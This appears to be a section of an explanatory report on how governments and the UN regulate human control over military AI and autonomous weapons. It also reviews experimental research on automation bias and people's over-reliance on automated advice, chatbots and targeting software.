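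British rules also cover more kinds of AI than the American directive. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all AI in British defence, not only in weapons. It requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI and to manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. The program that labelled the drilling rig a launcher would therefore be subject to specific rules in Britain, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover it.

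NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, cover AI in general. Allies must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", keep clear human responsibility, allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Using the word "appropriate" in two of these requirements probably made agreement easier, and it leaves each member to decide what is appropriate.

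Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The system spreads human control over stages that run from legal review and design through testing, training and military orders to an evaluation after the attack. This is a realistic picture of how armies work, and it means no one person has to catch every fault. But the system works only if the stages don't all depend on the same information. If testers never showed the software a drilling rig, for example, the trainers and the commander won't know how it responds to one either.

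China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but its definition would exempt nearly all of them. Its 2018 position paper defined these weapons by features such as a lack of human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to evolve beyond what people expect. An army could keep the brigade's drone out of this category by giving it an off switch. In 2022 China proposed to distinguish unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than Britain's, because a drone out of radio contact would break it.

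Russia agrees that human control matters but does not want a common rule about it. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide the forms and methods of control themselves, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

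| Government or body | What people must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Be involved in a way that suits the context | Before the attack, by setting limits, or during it |
| NATO | Use appropriate judgment and care; switch off a misbehaving system | During development and use |
| Australia | Apply a series of checks and controls | From design to the evaluation after an attack |
| China | Keep the weapon under control and able to be suspended | At any time during its operation |
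| Russia | Keep human control in a form the state chooses | Each state decides |

### The UN experts' draft

Since 2017 the CCW's members have mostly worked through a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

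The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". The phrase combines the campaigners' term "control" with the American "judgement" and the British "context-appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2026) told the group in January that the description mattered more than the term, but objected that the draft asked states to ensure such control without banning weapons that inherently lack it.

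Pakistan explained the terms "judgment" and "control" at a session in September 2025, according to *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. By this standard, the analyst who accepts the drilling rig has some control, since she can reject the entry, but too little evidence to judge well. The commander of the autonomous drone may exercise good judgment before launch but have no control afterwards.

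The December draft's practical measures require a person in a responsible chain of command to assess the legal obligations, and users to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. It must also allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", the draft does not require anyone to be able to intervene, so a drone that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself at a set time.

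At a consultation after the May 2025 draft, the chair had asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon makes its selection (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The draft allows for indirect control because it lists measures that people can complete before launch.

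The group reached consensus on a final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's definition. Under this definition, such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together", and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system.

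The definition depends on what a system can do. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, according to a United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when its users operate it as a semi-autonomous one.

The chair distinguished, as the American directive does, between a specific group of targets that soldiers have picked out and a class of targets. A weapon that finds the members of a class by itself still falls under the definition.

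The words "operating together" may also bring some targeting software into the definition. Article 36 (2025) had warned that an earlier phrase, "an integrated combination", could suggest that all the functions must be in one physical unit. Sari thinks the new wording could cover a loose network in which one machine supplies the data, another analyses it and a third attacks. In the strike on the drilling rig, the classifier and the missile would stay outside the definition as long as a person must select the truck before the missile can be launched. If the army connected them so that the classifier's output could trigger a launch, they could together form an autonomous weapon. Sari adds that states might then have to review the legality of components that are not themselves weapons, though he doubts that all the delegates intended this.

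### What the texts require about automation bias

Very few international texts mention automation bias. One that does is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so they can make informed judgments and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

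The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so it would apply to the analyst and her ranked list. An army that followed it would teach her what the classifier gets wrong. But training is the only measure it prescribes against the bias, so a government could comply while showing her a cropped still image with a score and giving her 15 seconds to decide.

The UN draft of May 2025 also named automation bias. The December version says that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", before deployment and, where applicable, throughout a weapon's life. This is broader than the declaration, since it could include changes to screen design or to the time allowed for a decision. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't name any measures. Other clauses call for understandable interfaces and for training in the limits of a weapon's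 autonomous functions, though they present these as ways to promote accountability and reduce unintended engagements.

Reaching Critical Will reports that the passages on bias earlier used the words "detect, correct or mitigate". The newer word, "prevent", is more ambitious, but the qualifier "as much as possible" weakens it somewhat. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

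The UN clause would not normally protect an analyst who reviews a machine's recommendations, because the draft covers weapons that can attack without such a review. Yet people are most exposed to automation bias when they do this kind of review. The clause could help a supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it, or a commander who trusts the weapon too readily when deciding whether to launch it.

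NATO's principles require allies to minimise unintended bias in AI and in data sets, which is a different problem from automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Biased data may cause a classifier to label too many farm vehicles as launchers, and automation bias may then lead an analyst to believe those labels. The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly by requiring makers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of this tendency. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

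### The September cuts and the November decision

The experts' final report is weaker than earlier drafts. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June 2026 version and found that it had dropped the requirement for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ban on using them when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It had also dropped the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself and a provision for reviewing modified weapons. The clause on automation bias may not have survived intact, since it was among provisions that delegations were cutting in the final week.

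The arguments over these cuts were partly about how well people can understand and predict such a weapon. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were standard in AI and robotics, and defined them. Traceability, for example, means recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct what happened. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a system that learns. Pakistan agreed, but maintained that weapons still have to be predictable.

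Israel also argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess likely harm using the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects, because battlefields are unpredictable. That fairly describes how the law treats a single attack. But a commander needs some idea of what the drone will do to make that assessment, and the deleted requirements would have helped to provide it. American policy still applies some of those requirements to America's own weapons, including realistic testing and technology that relevant personnel can audit. The United States opposed the clause on anticipating effects, arguing that it duplicated another provision.

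Delegates also disagreed over word order. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", while the September text has "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan, among others, resisted the change because "control" without "human" in front of it might include control by a machine. Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

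The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, had wanted the group to add to the draft. It supports banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulating the rest to ensure human control. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. It also listed the requirements on predictability and reliability among the elements that states had to keep.

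The ICRC gave several reasons for the ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

The ICRC wants to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. These remain military targets, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon. Earlier UN drafts had a similar restriction. Such a restriction would not have saved the drilling crew, because the drone was ordered to attack only rocket launchers, which are military by nature. The crew's protection would depend on the rules about predictability and testing, which are meant to reveal that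 the software cannot tell their truck from a launcher.

When the CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two plans circulating in October. The seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

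The conference chose the slower timetable and left out the commitment to a treaty. On 21 November it gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the experts have finished drafting it. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

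Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument, whereas before they could only assemble elements of one. But states have not settled the hardest questions, including whether to ban weapons that target people and how much human control is enough. The CCW decides by consensus, so the states that prevented a treaty mandate this year can also block a treaty in 2028.

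## Why do people rely too much on automated systems?

The UN draft and the Political Declaration both call for armed forces to reduce automation bias, but neither explains what causes it. Psychologists were studying the causes decades before armies had AI classifiers, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They used simple alarms, autopilots and electronic checklists that followed fixed rules. More recent experiments on chatbots and other current AI have confirmed some of their results and complicated others.

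### Missed alarms and wrong instructions

In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues tested whether people watch their instruments less closely when a machine monitors those instruments too. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a basic simulator on a PC. While using a joystick to keep a moving target centred, each student had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

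Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid made mistakes but the map and gauges were always right. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions about another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

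Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits, although the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 events did twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere.

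Adding a second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's next experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. These errors may occur partly because people hand over responsibility. In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A second analyst at the brigade's screen could easily assume that the classifier and her colleague had both checked the truck.

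### Where attention goes

An earlier experiment suggests it mattered that Skitka's students were busy with a joystick. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. For some of them, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

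After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine was steady in its reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied. Some of the steady routines were consistently poor, which suggests that consistent performance, and not only good performance, makes people complacent. A routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep watching it. When people only had to monitor the routine, they caught its failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was.

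Drawing on results like these, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays the central role in both. Busy people give less attention to a machine that has been working well because it seems to need little. They can also look at a display without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce the bias, since Skitka lowered the number of wrong instructions that students followed by teaching them about such errors.

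Experts also rely too much on automated systems. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75% did so, compared with 25% when using a traditional checklist. A later study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Among radiologists reading mammograms, wrong advice from software reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

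Knowing how a system works may not stop people from relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016, shortly before its first fatal crash in the United States. He had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review that found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart tracing or looking for cancer on a scan, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. The analyst who opens one entry at a time is in much the same position, and she may be looking straight at the picture of the drilling rig when she accepts the label.

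### The tasks left to the operator

Attention can return quickly once something has obviously gone wrong, but skill takes longer to recover. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

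Monitoring an automated system is harder when very little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not reliably solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from a machine is harder because the operator is out of practice and has not been following the process closely. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years monitoring a machine may have lost this skill, yet has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for what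 the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. The machine may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. Bainbridge points out that the person therefore can't check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. The analyst similarly can't retrace how the classifier got from the pixels to a score of 0.91, so she judges whether "rocket launcher" is plausible. The label seems plausible because the truck has a long tube on its back and is in a valley that rockets are fired from.

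The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Analysts who have never worked without a classifier could likewise lack the skills of their predecessors. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people. Her paper is mainly an argument from industrial practice, so it explains how skill could decay but doesn't measure how fast.

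### When more automation makes failures worse

By 2014, researchers had enough experiments to test part of this argument statistically. They pooled 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

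More automation went with better performance in routine work, with an average rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale where +1 means performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means it always fell. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34. People using more automation also tended to know less about what was going on. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

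The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six studies that covered this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, probably because people who choose an action themselves have to keep the situation in mind. In the strike on the drilling rig, the classifier that labels the truck analyses information, while the program that proposes an armed drone recommends an action. This evidence suggests that the commander's staff would find it harder to cope if the drone program failed than if the classifier did, even if both were equally accurate.

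The −0.90 figure calls for caution because not all six studies measured what happened after a breakdown. Most of the 18 studies used students, and the analysis recorded whether an effect was statistically significant but not how large it was. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. A targeting process with several headquarters, sensors and programs is surely complex in their sense. The pooled result gives armies a reason to test what happens when their software fails, but they can't use it to estimate the size of the effect.

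### One error in 400

Suppose the brigade gets a much better classifier, which mislabels only one in 400 of the entries it sends to the analyst. She reviews 40 entries a day, so there is about a 90% chance that a day's entries contain no errors. After ten days, more than a third of analysts in her position would still not have received a mislabeled entry. Those who had may not know it, because an analyst finds out only if somebody inspects the wreck.

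If a careful check takes three minutes, she would spend 20 hours checking 400 entries to find one mistake. Suppose she catches nine in ten wrong labels but also doubts two in every 100 correct ones. She would doubt about nine of the 400 labels, and about eight of those would be correct. If she rejected every label she doubted, she would make about eight mistakes, compared with one if she accepted everything. Relying heavily on the classifier is rational for her if all mistakes count the same.

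The two errors don't count the same here. If she accepts every entry, the brigade destroys one civilian truck, whereas rejecting the entries she doubts nearly always saves that truck but spares eight launchers. Accepting everything is better only if destroying the civilian truck is less than about nine times as bad as sparing a launcher. She can also ask for another look, which would take less than half an hour for nine disputed entries if the drones are free and the launchers stay where they are.

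The average error rate may also hide a weakness. Suppose 380 of the 400 entries are launchers in open desert, all correctly labelled, and the other 20 are lone trucks on farm tracks, including the drilling rig. The classifier is then wrong about one farm truck in 20, and she could check all 20 in an hour. But she can't learn this from the overall record of one error in 400.

People who override a good system often make things worse. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of cases. The advice was correct in about two-thirds of the cases where they overrode it. If an army trained its analysts only to be suspicious of AI advice, they could make more of these mistakes.

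### Shortcut, trust or saved effort?

Psychologists disagree about what goes on in someone's mind when they accept a wrong answer from a machine. The main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the person accepts the output | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental shortcut | Taking the output replaces the work of looking for evidence | People who err have mostly not looked at the contrary evidence |
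| Excess trust | The person believes that the machine knows better | Some people follow it even after seeing contrary evidence, and strong believers err most |
| Sensible saving of effort | Checking seems likely to cost more than it gains | People check more when mistakes are costly, checking is easy or the system is poor |

Jovchevski and colleagues base a moral distinction on the first two. In their terms, automation bias is weak when an operator doesn't consult evidence within easy reach, and strong when the operator sees the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. In the strong form, the operator gives up the judgment that the job requires. They exclude cases where nobody could reasonably have checked. An analyst with 15 seconds per entry may not be biased, in which case the fault would lie with whoever set her pace.

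Skitka's first experiment counts against the idea that people rely on machines simply because they overrate them. Her students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They could have caught each error by glancing at the gauge, so following the aid saved them little effort. The result best fits the explanation that people use the aid as a mental shortcut.

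Trust seems to matter more when the evidence is easy to see. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in other work that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted obedience when all the contrary information was in plain view. When people had to work to find that information, belief predicted obedience much less, and vigilance and effort mattered more. The same analyst may therefore accept the label without opening the morning's video because that would take time, and accept it despite the visible joints of the drilling mast because the software is usually right.

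A more recent experiment also supports more than one explanation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers asked 2,784 people to correct AI suggestions while labelling data. People were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Whole organisations can defer to a machine in this way. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

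If people rely on automated systems only to save effort, they should take more care when mistakes cost them money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some could ask an AI system, chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong. When participants with AI access gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI slightly less often, 4.93 times instead of 5.44. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, compared with 33% for people who had the same money at stake but no AI.

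Incentives reduced the damage, as the effort explanation predicts, but most of it remained. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the rest, because the advice was bad. That follows only if the participants could have known it was bad. Someone who finds chatbots helpful every day might reasonably expect one to know a film better than they do. Ten cents also gives people much less reason to be careful than the stakes of an air strike do.

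Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single fault in the user. They described several mechanisms behind such errors and noted that training and new procedures, which organisations favour, do not address all of them. For example, an army that blames excessive trust will warn its analysts against trusting the system too much, even if the problem is that the video takes four minutes to load.

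### Advice in fluent prose

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two ways in which large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ from the old cockpit aids. The models explain themselves in fluent language, which makes them seem more credible, and they give advice on almost any subject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that these qualities increase the risk of over-reliance. Unlike a warning light, which gives no reasons, a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

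Such advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, the share fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were more confident even though they gave far fewer correct answers. With no money at stake, their confidence averaged 76, compared with about 30 for people without AI.

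The analyst's equivalent of answering "I don't know" is asking for another look. If a system's persuasive summaries of each target made her less likely to ask, they would weaken the review even if she could still reject any entry. Nobody in these experiments was choosing targets, so the results don't show that analysts would respond this way, but they are a reason to test such systems on analysts.

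People clearly still make the commission errors of the 1990s when they use current AI. Divided attention seems to play a smaller role, since these participants answered one question at a time and weren't also steering an aircraft. But Skitka's students could check a gauge, while people who had forgotten the colour of a cartoon turtle had nothing to check. They were accepting a claim they couldn't verify rather than ignoring evidence in front of them. Much of this behaviour might not count as automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use.

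More explanation doesn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a richer display raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. People agreed more often whether the advice was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that pointed to the joints of the drilling mast could help the analyst check the label, but a paragraph on why rocket trucks favour farm tracks would probably just make the label more convincing.

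There is less new evidence on loss of skill. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Bainbridge was concerned with years of disuse, which a short experiment can't reproduce. The new result adds that people may not notice what they have failed to learn, so an analyst's sense of her own competence would be a poor guide to whether she could work without the software.

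Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right but all failed on the hardest question. As a model improves, following its advice becomes more reasonable and its mistakes become rarer, so its user is like the analyst who meets one error in 400.

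The largest change from the older account of complacency may be in how trust begins. In that account, people become complacent as a machine proves reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied heavily on language models from the start and relied on them less only after seeing them fail. Participants answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers had instructed some models always to argue for the correct answer and others always to argue for the wrong one.

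When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well. The consistently correct model persuaded them 67% of the time, and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. The wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the correct one 38%, a difference the researchers did not treat as meaningful. Conversation persuaded people considerably more than a bare statement of the answer did. In an experiment with feedback, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

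These were students answering puzzles, and an officer who knows the valley might be better at resisting bad advice. But some of the students learned within minutes whether the advice had been right, which the analyst usually doesn't. After the strike on the drilling rig, her feedback was a report of a destroyed vehicle.

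## What have experiments on military decisions found?

In a small number of experiments, people have made military decisions with a machine's advice, and in a few of these the participants were cadets or soldiers. The results look more reassuring than those from studies of cockpit automation and chatbots. In one experiment, American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. In others, Australian cadets took little notice of an AI's labels, and Israeli soldiers preferred human advisers to software. But none of these experiments recreated the job of an analyst who works long shifts with a nearly always correct classifier and who rarely learns which of its labels were wrong.

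### Choosing which missile to redirect

In the early 2000s, the U.S. Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike and wanted some to circle until a target appeared. An operator would then have to choose quickly which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined how much of that choice a computer should make.

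The researchers separated finding the missiles that could reach and destroy the target from choosing the best one. Finding them mostly means applying rules about fuel and warheads, which a computer can do for 128 missiles far more easily than a person can. Choosing the best one may depend on something only the operator knows, such as an intelligence report that another target will probably appear soon. If the computer recommends a missile, the operator may never consider that report.

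Cummings and Guerlain tested two versions of a missile-retargeting display on 64 engineering students, who trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz on it. The students worked from printed sketches. One version showed only data about the missiles, and the other also marked suggested choices with icons. The researchers concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could produce automation bias, so their design automated the retargeting decision as little as possible. Students with paper sketches are a weak substitute for a ship's crew, but the experiment was cheap and came early enough to influence the design.

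### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Horowitz also ran the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy.

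After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave an answer in each round. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

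People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their interpretation, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

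If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make some soldiers rely on it more than they should. But the rate of changed answers is a poor measure of over-reliance, because it counts both people who accepted good advice and people who accepted bad advice. The most knowledgeable participants changed their answers less often, but that doesn't show they were better at judging when to change them. There were also few of them, with only 25 of the 9,016 participants getting both knowledge questions completely right.

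A bigger problem is that participants may have been guessing. During practice, with clear pictures and no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their answer when an adviser disagrees, especially one that has supposedly been extensively tested, so much of the switching in this experiment may have been sensible.

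Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public can stand in for the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft, because they see no reason to expect the two groups to do the task differently. West Point cadets later took the same test and got 77% right in practice.

### Counting the cadets' mistakes

Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and taken part in the earlier survey in 2022. The researchers thought officers might rely on AI more than civilians because combat rewards speed, or less because West Point teaches cadets about AI and they expect to use it in war.

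The main analysis covered AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Kahn and colleagues counted switching to wrong advice as automation bias, which occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' rounds and 9.0% of the public's. They counted not following correct advice as algorithm aversion, and its rate was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public.

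These percentages are easy to misread because they appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice. According to the paper, the analysis was limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the larger set. For example, 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519. The advice was right in roughly half of these rounds, so participants could have followed wrong advice only in the other half.

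| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (assuming half) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Cases counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice (assuming half) | about 89% | about 90% |

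Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. It predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, which agrees with the table's estimates. These are the better figures for how often wrong advice misled people. The cadets' rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Even these figures include people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so they had nothing to switch. During practice, cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. If they were as accurate in the wrong-advice rounds, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 200 of their 258 rounds and abandoned it in 20, or one in ten. The public would have started with the right answer in about 414 rounds and abandoned it in 143, or roughly one in three. These numbers are only illustrative, because participants were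 probably less accurate under time pressure, but they suggest that the real gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

A more serious problem is that the 229 aversion cases almost certainly include cadets who had already given the right answer and sensibly kept it when the AI's advice matched. If all 229 were cadets rejecting correct advice, their first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 rounds, which is hardly possible for people who got 77% right in practice.

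The paper therefore doesn't establish that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public, or that aversion was more common than automation bias in either group. To measure aversion, the researchers would need to count only people who first answered incorrectly and then received correct advice. They acknowledge a related limitation, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own answers.

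### Did training make the difference?

The cadets made fewer errors from automation bias, but the study cannot show that training was the reason, because nobody assigned some cadets to training and others to none. West Point chooses whom to admit, and 45% of the cadets invited to take the survey completed it, so those who responded might have done just as well before their first class on AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference, but they treat it as a likely explanation and conclude that education can reduce such biases.

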